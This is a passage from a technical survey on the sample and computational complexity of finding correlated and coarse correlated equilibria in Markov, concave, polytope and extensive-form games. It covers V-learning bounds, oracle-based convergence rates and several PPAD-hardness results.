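Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds an ε-CCE within about $H^5SA/ε^2$ episodes and an ε-CE within about $H^5SA^2/ε^2$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions that any player has. Both bounds depend on the number of players only through logarithmic factors. The best earlier method for general-sum games, a centralised algorithm, needs about $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/ε^2$ episodes, which grows exponentially with the number of players because it includes the product of their action counts.

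One drawback of V-learning is that players must store their past strategies. This takes about $HSK\sum_i A_i$ numbers, compared with $HS\prod_i A_i$ for a full table of joint probabilities. With ten players and ten actions each, the stored strategies take less space than the table if training lasts fewer than 100 million episodes, but with only two players they almost always take more.

Other methods produce a Markov CCE, in which the joint distribution of actions depends only on the step and the current state. The players need fresh shared randomness at each step, so they learn nothing about later draws from the history, and they have no records to replay. SPoCMAR was the first method to find such policies without exponential dependence on the number of players. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) introduced a faster method, AVLPR.

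The table compares these bounds for ten players, with $H = S = A = 10$ and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column shows only how the methods compare.

| Method | Result | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised algorithm | CE or CCE | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/ε^2$ | $10^{16}$ |
| V-learning | CCE | $H^5SA/ε^2$ | $10^7$ |
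| V-learning | CE | $H^5SA^2/ε^2$ | $10^8$ |
| SPoCMAR | Markov CCE | $H^{10}S^3A/ε^3$ | $10^{14}$ |
| AVLPR | Markov CCE | $H^6S^2A/ε^2$ | $10^9$ |
| Lower bound for any method | CE or CCE | $H^3SA/ε^2$ | $10^5$ |

For CCE, V-learning is within a factor of $H^2$ of the lower bound. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ to how V-learning updates its estimates and suggest that a more careful analysis of regret could remove the other. For Markov CCE and CE with policies that can vary by step, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) still listed the optimal number of episodes as an open question in July 2026.

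Players who have a simulator can do better, because they can try any combination of actions in any state without first reaching it. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives a method that finds an ε-CCE from about $H^4S\sum_i A_i/ε^2$ simulated steps. In the example above this is $10^7$ steps, as many as in a million episodes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method's step count is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the number of players is fixed, and leaves open whether it can be improved when that number grows.

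Nash equilibrium is harder to learn as well as to compute. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), which independently developed similar methods for CE and CCE, points out that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. This lower bound holds without any assumption about PPAD.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games where a player's reward depends on their own action and the total of everyone else's actions, as when electricity prices depend on total demand. A player who observes the total can work out the immediate reward that each of their other actions would have earned. The paper's bounds on players' gains from deviating are of the same order as V-learning's in the worst case, and tighter when the totals are predictable. In simulations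 of an electricity grid, users had less to gain by deviating from the learned policies than from those produced by earlier methods.

### Faster convergence with more feedback

After $T$ episodes of V-learning, ε is proportional to $T^{-1/2}$. Cai and colleagues note that this is the best possible rate when players must learn the game by playing it.

Faster rates require much more information. In each round, for every state, step and action of their own, players learn the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state, given the other players' current strategies. Cai and colleagues describe this as access to a reward oracle and a transition oracle. These methods also produce policies that replay past strategies using a common seed. The main results, leaving out the dependence on everything except $T$, are:

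| Work | Equilibrium | ε after $T$ rounds | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning, 2021 | CE or CCE | $T^{-1/2}$ | Own rewards and states |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | CCE | $T^{-3/4}$ | Oracles |
| Erez and colleagues, 2023 | CE, with deviations that ignore history | $T^{-1/4}$ | Oracles |
| Cai and colleagues, 2024 | CE | $\log^2 T/T$ | Oracles |
| Mao and colleagues, 2024 | CE, with deviations that ignore history | $\log T/T$ | Oracles |
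| Mao and colleagues, 2024 | CCE | $\log^5 T/T$ | Oracles |
| Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025 | CCE | $\log T/T$ | Oracles |

The powers of the logarithm make a large difference in practice. At a million rounds, $\log^5 T/T$ is about 0.5, while $\log T/T$ is about 0.000014. If all the constants were equal, Mao and colleagues' rate for CCE would fall below the older $T^{-3/4}$ rate only after about $10^{39}$ rounds, and Yorulmaz and Basar's after about 5,500.

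Mao and colleagues divide learning into long stages and update the value estimates only between stages. In November 2025, Yorulmaz and Basar instead updated the estimates continually. They also slowed the learning of players who do too well, as Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina had done for ordinary games.

The oracles reduce the number of rounds the algorithm needs, but learning still requires experience from playing the game. Cai and colleagues point out that players without oracles can approximate them from a polynomial number of samples, but to collect those samples they must play the game many times in every round of the algorithm.

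All of these methods need shared randomness to play the final policy. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give a method in which players never share random numbers. The record of the strategies they actually used is itself an approximate CCE, even against deviations that depend on the history. However, the method converges at a rate of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, which gets much slower as episodes get longer. Halving ε takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a game with one step, and about 1,300 times as many in a game with ten steps.

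## Where the relaxations become hard themselves

V-learning finds a CE or CCE quickly partly because the policy it outputs has few restrictions. The policy can change from step to step and combine an enormous number of past strategies, and players see each recommendation only when they need it. Removing one of these freedoms can make finding the equilibrium as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding a CE can also become this hard in games with very large strategy sets.

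### Policies that never change

The Markov games so far ended after $H$ steps. A discounted Markov game goes on forever, and a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $γ^t$, where the discount factor $γ$ is below 1. A stationary Markov policy has a short description because it assigns one joint distribution of actions to each state and draws from it afresh on every visit. Every finite discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, which is also a stationary Markov CCE.

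Finding a CCE is easy if the policy may change over time. With rewards of at most 1 and $γ = 0.9$, the discounted rewards after step 66 total less than 0.01, so an algorithm can ignore them and work backwards from step 66. It uses linear programming to find a CCE of that step's game in each state. The players' expected payoffs are the values of reaching those states, and the algorithm uses them to solve the step before.

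Backward induction cannot compute a stationary policy because there is no last step to start from. The value of a state depends on how the players act in it, and they must play a CCE of a game whose payoffs include that same value. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2023 that finding even an approximate stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard for two players, with the approximation error ε and the discount factor both constant.

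Their proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters in each state. A stationary Markov policy correlates actions only within a single draw, so the correlation has no effect in these games. Replacing every joint distribution with the product of its marginals therefore changes nobody's payoff and turns a CCE into a Nash equilibrium. This left open the possibility that stationary CCE are hard to find only when they can be converted to Nash equilibria in this way.

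*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* ruled this out in July 2026. It studies two-player games in which both players affect the rewards, but only one, the controller, determines the next state. A CCE of such a game can involve real correlation, but finding an approximate one is still PPAD-hard for any fixed $γ$ with $1/16 \le γ < 1$.

The proof encodes a circuit. Each variable has a state in which both players choose 0 or 1, and the second player's probability of choosing 1 represents the variable's value. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller. If the controller plays 1 with probability 0.99, the second player could match 99% of the time by always playing 1, so a CCE must let them match at least that often. This requires them to play 1 at least 98% of the time. The controller's action affects the controller's own payoff only through which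 state comes next. The values of the next states are set so that the controller's best action is the correct output of a logic gate.

This version of the proof requires the CCE condition to hold from every state. If the condition only has to hold from the start of play, the proof for constant ε assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI proved two months later.

The same games have another kind of CCE that is easy to find. The players can run no-regret algorithms over stationary policies, because each player's payoff is linear in their own policy when the policies are suitably described. The record of play is a CCE in which a random seed picks one stationary policy for each player at the start, and the players follow those policies forever. The seed correlates the players' actions across different states and visits, which a stationary Markov CCE does not allow. The problem becomes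 PPAD-hard only when the policy may not use a seed that persists throughout play.

### Mixtures of a few independent policies

When players learn independently, their joint play in each round is a product policy, so their play over T rounds is a mixture of at most T product policies. Foster and colleagues define SparseCCE as the problem of finding, by any method, a CCE of a Markov game that mixes only a few product policies. A solution always exists, because a Nash equilibrium is a CCE that uses a single product policy.

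A reduction in which a deviating player learns to predict the others shows that, unless PPAD equals P, no polynomial-time algorithm solves SparseCCE for two players with Markov policies. This holds even for a central algorithm that is given the whole game and controls every player, so the difficulty does not come from the players' lack of information or communication.

Foster and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard with three players even when policies can depend on the history, which could have made it easier by letting players deter deviations with threats of later punishment. This result needs the slightly stronger assumption that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in PPAD. They also prove, without any such assumption, that if $n$ players have to learn the game by playing it, any algorithm that finds a sequence of product policies with low regret for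 everyone needs exponentially many episodes in $n$. In an ordinary game, polynomially many are enough.

Players can get around these results in two ways. They can settle for low regret against deviations that ignore the history, which independent learners can achieve efficiently, or they can use a common random seed to recombine their past strategies after learning, as in V-learning.

### Constraints that tie players together

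In a generalized game, one player's choices limit what the others may do. For example, firms may share a limited supply of electricity, or a bidder's spending may depend on rival bids. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an approximate CCE in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two players and inverse-polynomial ε.

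They illustrate the idea with a two-player zero-sum game in which both players have the same actions. The column player's payoff matrix is $B$, and the row player's is $-B$. A constraint on the row player requires both players to have the same marginal, $h$. The row player can therefore commit only to $h$, while the column player can commit to any mixed strategy $y$. If $B(z)$ is the column player's expected payoff in a CCE $z$, the two conditions are

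$$-B(z) \ge -h^\top B h, \qquad B(z) \ge h^\top B y \ \text{ for every } y.$$

Adding them gives $h^\top B h \ge h^\top B y$ for every $y$. The only term that depends on correlation cancels, so $h$ must be a best response to itself. For a suitable $B$, finding such an $h$ is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. Linear programming does not handle the constraint, even though it is linear in $z$, because the set of deviations open to the row player depends on $h$, which is also unknown, and this brings back a product of unknowns.

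### Recommendations for the whole game

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), players see their whole plan before play starts. Working backwards from average payoffs can then fail, because a player can learn from the advice about a later step that their payoff will be below average. In the game with the two concerts, for example, player 1 would rather stop than enter with a plan to choose Stravinsky.

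In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by using a constant-expectation CE in each state, meaning a CE in which a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same whatever the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, because all the actions a player uses in it earn the same expected payoff.

The coin toss between the two concerts does not have this property, since player 1 earns 2 after hearing "Bach" and 1 after hearing "Stravinsky". Suppose instead that the mediator is equally likely to send both players to Bach, both to Stravinsky, or player 1 to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky. If player 1 hears "Bach", player 2 is equally likely to be at either concert, so obeying earns $(2+0)/2 = 1$ on average and switching would earn 1/2. If player 1 hears "Stravinsky", player 2 is certain to be there, so obeying again earns 1. The same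 holds for player 2 with the concerts swapped. Each player therefore expects 1 whichever recommendation they hear, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Let $v_i$ be player $i$'s constant expected payoff. For every action $a_i$, the distribution $p$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = v_i \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, as the equations for Nash equilibrium do, but there is only one $v_i$ per player, however many actions the players have. An algorithm can try every combination of $v_i$ values on a grid with spacing ε and solve a linear program for each. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 10,000 linear programs for two players and about $10^{12}$ for six.

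In a Markov game, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds an approximate constant-expectation CE for every state. The mediator then draws the recommendations for different states independently. Reading the whole plan tells a player nothing about what the others will do in other states, and reaching any later state is still worth about the same to them. Obeying is therefore nearly optimal even for a player who knows their whole plan and the history. With $S$ states, $H$ steps, $n$ players and at most $A$ actions each, the method finds an ε-NFCE in time

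$$S\,(AH/ε)^{O(n)},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of digits of the input. For a fixed number of players, this is polynomial in the size of the game and $1/ε$.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that a much better algorithm is unlikely if recommendations must be independent across states. Even with two steps, the problem is PPAD-hard in succinct games with many players when ε is of order $1/n$, and in three-player games when ε is exponentially small. A better algorithm might still be possible if the mediator can correlate recommendations across states.

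The constant-expectation condition makes the problem PPAD-hard even in two-player table games when ε is exponentially small. The reduction starts from games in which the sum of the two payoff matrices has rank 2. These games are in a sense fairly close to zero-sum games, where the sum has rank 0. Linear programming provides a high-accuracy algorithm for CE, but that algorithm no longer works once this one natural condition is added.

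### Very large strategy sets

In a concave game, each player chooses a point in a closed, bounded, convex set, and each player's payoff is a concave function of their own point. A simple case is a two-player game in table form, where the points are mixed strategies and the payoffs are linear. Other sets can be far more complicated, such as the cube $[0,1]^d$, which has $2^d$ corners but needs only $2d$ inequalities to describe. A game with such a set is not of polynomial type, so the ellipsoid algorithm for succinct games does not apply. In a CE of a concave game, the mediator recommends a point to each player, and no player can profit by using a function that maps each recommended point to a point in their set.

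In May 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding a CE of a concave game with quadratic payoffs is at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a contraction, a map that brings points closer together. In October, the same six researchers strengthened this to PPAD-hardness in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, and in November they added the new proof to the earlier paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the central argument after they had studied the problem for most of a year.

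#### From correlated equilibria to fixed sets

A fixed set of a continuous map $f$ is a non-empty finite set of points $S$ such that

$$S \subseteq \operatorname{conv} f(S),$$

where $\operatorname{conv} f(S)$, the convex hull of $f(S)$, contains all weighted averages of the images of points in $S$. A fixed set with one point is just a fixed point. The map $f(x) = 1 - x$ on the interval $[0,1]$ has only one fixed point, 1/2, but $\{0, 1\}$ is a fixed set because $f$ swaps its two points.

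To connect fixed sets with CE, take a game in which player 1 picks $x$ and player 2 picks $y$ from the cube $[0,1]^d$, with payoffs

$$u_1 = -\|x - y\|^2, \qquad u_2 = -\|y - f(x)\|^2.$$

Player 1 chooses a point $x$ and tries to match player 2's point $y$, while player 2 tries to match $f(x)$. In a pure Nash equilibrium $x = y = f(x)$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $f$.

In a CE, a player who receives a recommendation knows only the conditional distribution of the other player's point. Since the mean minimizes the average squared distance to a random point, player 1 follows a recommendation $x$ only if $x$ is the mean of $y$ given that recommendation, and player 2 follows $y$ only if $y$ is the mean of $f(x)$ given that recommendation. Every recommended $x$ is therefore a weighted average of images of recommended points $x$, so these points form a fixed set. Finding a CE is thus at least as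 hard as finding a fixed set.

#### Why fixed sets are as hard as fixed points

The simplest fixed sets with more than one point are cycles, in which $f$ maps each point to the next. To see why short cycles are no easier to find than fixed points, replace $f$ with

$$f_α(x) = (1-α)\,x + α f(x),$$

which moves each point only a fraction $α$ of the way to its image. This does not change the fixed points. If distances are scaled so that the cube has diameter 1, each step of a cycle of $f_α$ has length at most $α$, so a cycle of $k$ points fits in a region of width $kα$. The displacements $f(x) - x$ add up to zero around the cycle, because it returns to its start. If $f$ has a limit on how much it stretches distances, the displacements in such a small region are almost equal. They can then add up to zero only if each is almost zero. For small enough $α$, every point of the cycle is therefore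 an approximate fixed point.

Other fixed sets can survive this change of scale. Suppose $f$ maps 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.8. Then $\{0.3, 0.7\}$ is a fixed set, because both points lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With $α = 0.1$, the images are 0.29 and 0.71, and both points still lie between them. In fact, they form a fixed set at every scale, although $f$ moves each of them by 0.1. But the weights have to change with the scale:

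$$0.3 = \tfrac56 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0.8 = \tfrac{41}{42} \cdot 0.29 + \tfrac{1}{42} \cdot 0.71.$$

The proof exploits this by forcing one set of weights to work at several scales. It builds a map $g$ on $r$ copies of the cube, with a different scale in each copy:

$$g(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(r)}) = \big(f_{α_1}(x^{(1)}), \dots, f_{α_r}(x^{(r)})\big).$$

Each element of a fixed set of $g$ consists of $r$ points, one in each copy, and the same weights apply in every copy. In the example, averaging with weights 5/6 and 1/6 shrinks the gap between the two images by a third. If $f$ stretches no distance more than fivefold, then at $α = 0.1$ the map stretches distances at most 1.4-fold, which is too little to restore the gap. The two points in that copy must therefore coincide at a fixed point of $f$.

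With more points, the weights define a random walk on the fixed set, and the proof considers longer walks at smaller scales. The entropy of the walk's endpoint never decreases as the walk gets longer, but with $k$ points it never exceeds $\ln k$. So the entropy grows by at most $(\ln k)/r$ at one or more of $r$ scales, and at such a scale the points the walk is likely to reach lie close together. As in the case of cycles, their displacements are almost equal and average almost zero, so at least one of the points is an approximate fixed point. The number of scales only needs to grow with $\log k$, so the new map has about $d \log d$ dimensions when $k$ is polynomial in $d$.

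#### The limits on support and accuracy

For every constant $C$, there is a constant $c$ such that finding a $d^{-c}$-approximate CE with at most $d^C$ strategy combinations in its support is PPAD-hard. This holds even for two-player games where each player's payoff is quadratic in their own strategy. An algorithm that can only look up payoffs needs about $2^{d/\log d}$ lookups, whether or not PPAD equals P.

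These theorems require ε to be small compared with the number of combinations allowed. Without that condition, an algorithm can easily find an approximate fixed set by starting at any point, applying $f$ about $1/ε$ times, and listing the points it visits. For ε = 0.01, this takes about 100 points in any number of dimensions.

Unless PPAD equals P, the theorems rule out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $d$ and the number of digits of accuracy, as linear programming's is for table games. They do not rule out an algorithm that is polynomial in $d$ and $1/ε$, because its list of combinations could grow as ε shrinks. For Nash equilibrium in two-player table games, Chen, Deng and Teng ruled out algorithms polynomial in $1/ε$ as well, under the same assumption.

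The payoffs in the copying game are curved, but the hardness extends to polytope games, where linear inequalities define the strategy sets and each payoff is linear in each player's own strategy. Expanding the square gives

$$-\|x-y\|^2 = 2\langle x, y\rangle - \|x\|^2 - \|y\|^2.$$

The first term is already linear in $x$, and player 1 has no control over the last. For the middle term, player 1 also chooses auxiliary numbers and incurs a linear penalty that the constraints keep at or above $\|x\|^2$. Player 1 minimizes this penalty, and its minimum is very close to $\|x\|^2$. About 20 inequalities per coordinate can approximate each square by 1,024 straight pieces, with an error below $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. A fixed number of extra players hold copies of $x$, so computing $f$ does not require multiplying one player's numbers together.

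In polytope games, finding an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium (CE) with polynomial-size support is PPAD-hard when ε is exponentially small. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, now a theorem, extends this hardness to some inverse-polynomial ε. The same hardness results apply to finding a mixture of Nash equilibria, since every such mixture is a CE.

### Limits on learning

Learning might seem a promising way to get a running time polynomial in $1/ε$. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that players with large strategy sets can need exponentially many rounds to reach low swap regret. If $d$ is the number of possible endings of a player's decision tree, there are trees for which no learner can guarantee average swap regret below ε within

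$$\exp\!\big(c \cdot \min\{d^{1/14},\, ε^{-1/6}\}\big)$$

rounds, for some constant $c > 0$. The bound needs no complexity assumption and holds even for linear payoffs, a learner with unlimited computing power, and an adversary who fixes the whole sequence of payoffs in advance.

In the proof, the learner picks a branch, the environment sends one of $n$ signals, and the learner answers plus or minus. A plan for one branch is a list of $n$ signs, one for each signal. Two random lists agree on about half their entries, so the adversary can choose exponentially many plans that are almost unrelated. In each round, it rewards the learner for agreeing with one of them. Because the signs are random, the learner cannot prepare for a plan that has not appeared. This lets the adversary imitate a normal-form game with exponentially many actions, for which Dagan and colleagues had already proved a lower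 bound.

The bound's exponential growth matters only for very large $d$. Ignoring the constant, $d^{1/14}$ reaches 10 only when $d$ is $10^{14}$, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 rounds. The bound also assumes an adversary. In table games, players who all use the same gradual method can achieve much lower regret than any method guarantees against an adversary, and this theorem does not rule out something similar here. The theorem also does not apply to algorithms that compute a CE without learning.

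### Games in tree form

An extensive-form game, such as poker, is a tree in which players and chance move in turn, and players may not see everything that has happened. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart, and a plan specifies an action for each of the player's information sets. The number of plans can be exponential in the size of the tree. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden asked in 2008 how hard it is to find a CE of such a game when players receive their whole plans in advance.

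Cheval and colleagues proved in November 2026 that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any number of players, as long as players never forget what they knew or did. They used GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive the results. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with exponentially small ε, a problem already known to be in PPAD.
2. It rewrites each player's strategy as a mixture of a few plans. Multiplying these mixtures together could still give exponentially many combinations when there are many players.
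3. It selects a small number of combinations and gives them probabilities that leave the gain from every deviation unchanged. For a tree with $N$ endings, at most $1 + N(N-1)$ combinations are enough, or 9,901 when $N = 100$.
4. It solves a linear program for exact probabilities on those combinations. If no exact NFCE existed on them, the best distribution would leave some player a gain larger than ε, because the numbers in the game have a limited number of digits. The approximate solution shows that this is not the case.

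This upper bound means that finding an NFCE is no harder than finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in general. The evidence that it is equally hard is weaker, because Cheval and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness for two players only when the NFCE must use at most a specified number of combinations, quadratic in the size of the game. One such limit is $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$, where $d_i$ is the sum, over player $i$'s information sets, of the number of available actions minus one.

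That limit is just large enough to allow a Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes $d_i + 1$ plans. If $d_1 = d_2 = 10$, it allows 121 combinations, while the algorithm's guarantee is 221. A polynomial-time algorithm that produced an NFCE with 221 combinations would not contradict the theorem. Whether such an algorithm exists is still open, and the hardness result for polytope games does not settle the question, because those polytopes do not come from game trees.

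Finding an NFCE with a high total payoff is much harder. Florian Horn proved in 2026 that deciding whether some NFCE has a total payoff above a given level is EXPTIME-hard. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and some of them provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. This problem therefore has none either, regardless of any assumption about PPAD or NP.

### Deviations that remain manageable

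Restricting how players may deviate can make equilibria easy to find again, even when players have exponentially many plans. In a CCE, a player can deviate only by committing to a fixed strategy, so ordinary no-regret algorithms are enough to find one. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), players receive each recommendation only when they reach the information set where it applies. Huang and von Stengel gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an EFCE in 2008.

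Linear deviations lead to a stronger concept than EFCE. A plan can be represented as a vector with one entry for each ending of the tree, 1 if the plan allows that ending and 0 otherwise. A linear deviation applies one fixed linear map to every recommended plan. In 2025, Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues gave efficient algorithms, even for general concave games, for computing and learning equilibria in which no player can gain from a linear deviation.

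Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues extended the approach to low-dimensional deviations, which are linear in a polynomial number of features of the plan. For example, if a plan has 100 coordinates, quadratic deviations are linear in 5,151 features, which are the products of at most two coordinates.

These algorithms depend on how the mediator can respond to a given deviation $φ$. If payoffs are linear, the mediator only needs a distribution over points $x$ whose average does not change when $φ$ acts on them. Such a distribution is easy to approximate. If the mediator applies $φ$ repeatedly and picks one of the first $M$ points $x_0, \dots, x_{M-1}$ at random, the average change is

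$$\frac1M \sum_{t=0}^{M-1} \big[φ(x_t) - x_t\big] = \frac{x_M - x_0}{M},$$

which vanishes as $M$ grows. The ellipsoid method can make it exponentially small in polynomial time. For curved payoffs, matching the average is not enough. To make $φ$ unprofitable for every concave payoff function, the points have to form a fixed set, which is easy to find approximately but PPAD-hard to find at high accuracy with few points.

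The table shows what is known for a fixed number of players. "Efficient" means in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits of accuracy.

| Allowed deviations | Tree games | Polytope games | General concave games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategies (CCE) | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Low-dimensional | Efficient | Efficient | Polynomial in $1/ε$; high accuracy is at least as hard as fixed points of contractions |
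| All (CE or NFCE) | In PPAD; hard under certain support limits | PPAD-hard with limited support | PPAD-hard with limited support |

In concave games with quadratic payoffs, finding a full correlated equilibrium (CE) is PPAD-hard, but an equilibrium that rules out only profitable low-dimensional deviations can be computed efficiently. Tractability in these games therefore depends on which deviations the equilibrium must rule out.

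### How much of the contrast with Nash equilibrium survives

The textbook claim that CE and CCE are easier to find than Nash equilibria still holds for games in table form and for succinct games of polynomial type whose expected payoffs are easy to compute.

For larger strategy sets, the computational advantage of correlated equilibria over Nash equilibria depends on the accuracy ε, and it is still large when ε is constant. The methods of Dagan and colleagues and of Peng and Rubinstein find an ε-approximate CE of a concave game in polynomial time for any constant ε. Under PPAD-ETH, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time for some constant ε, even in a two-player table game.

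The comparison is less clear at inverse-polynomial ε. Finding a CE is PPAD-hard if its support must be small, but an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $1/ε$ may still exist. Such an algorithm does exist for Markov games with a fixed number of players, even when players see their whole plans. At exponentially small ε, CE has no known advantage in polytope games unless its support is allowed to be very large.

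*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* therefore overstates its result by describing computing a CE of a polytope game as "polynomial-time equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium" without mentioning these conditions. Its theorems show that convexity is not enough to make an equilibrium easy to find. The set of CE is convex in all of these games, but when there are exponentially many plans, describing a point in that set can take exponentially many numbers. Short descriptions exist, but finding one can require solving a fixed-point problem.

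The contrast with Nash equilibrium is most secure for CCE, because each of its hardness results adds a requirement to the definition: the policy must be stationary, the mixture must be short, or the players' constraints must depend on one another. The contrast is less secure for CE because players must be unable to gain by applying any function to their recommendations, and the number of such functions grows much faster than the number of strategies. In a game with long plans, a designer who wants an efficient algorithm and protection against informed deviations can use EFCE or rule out only linear deviations, provided that players cannot profit from more complicated ones.
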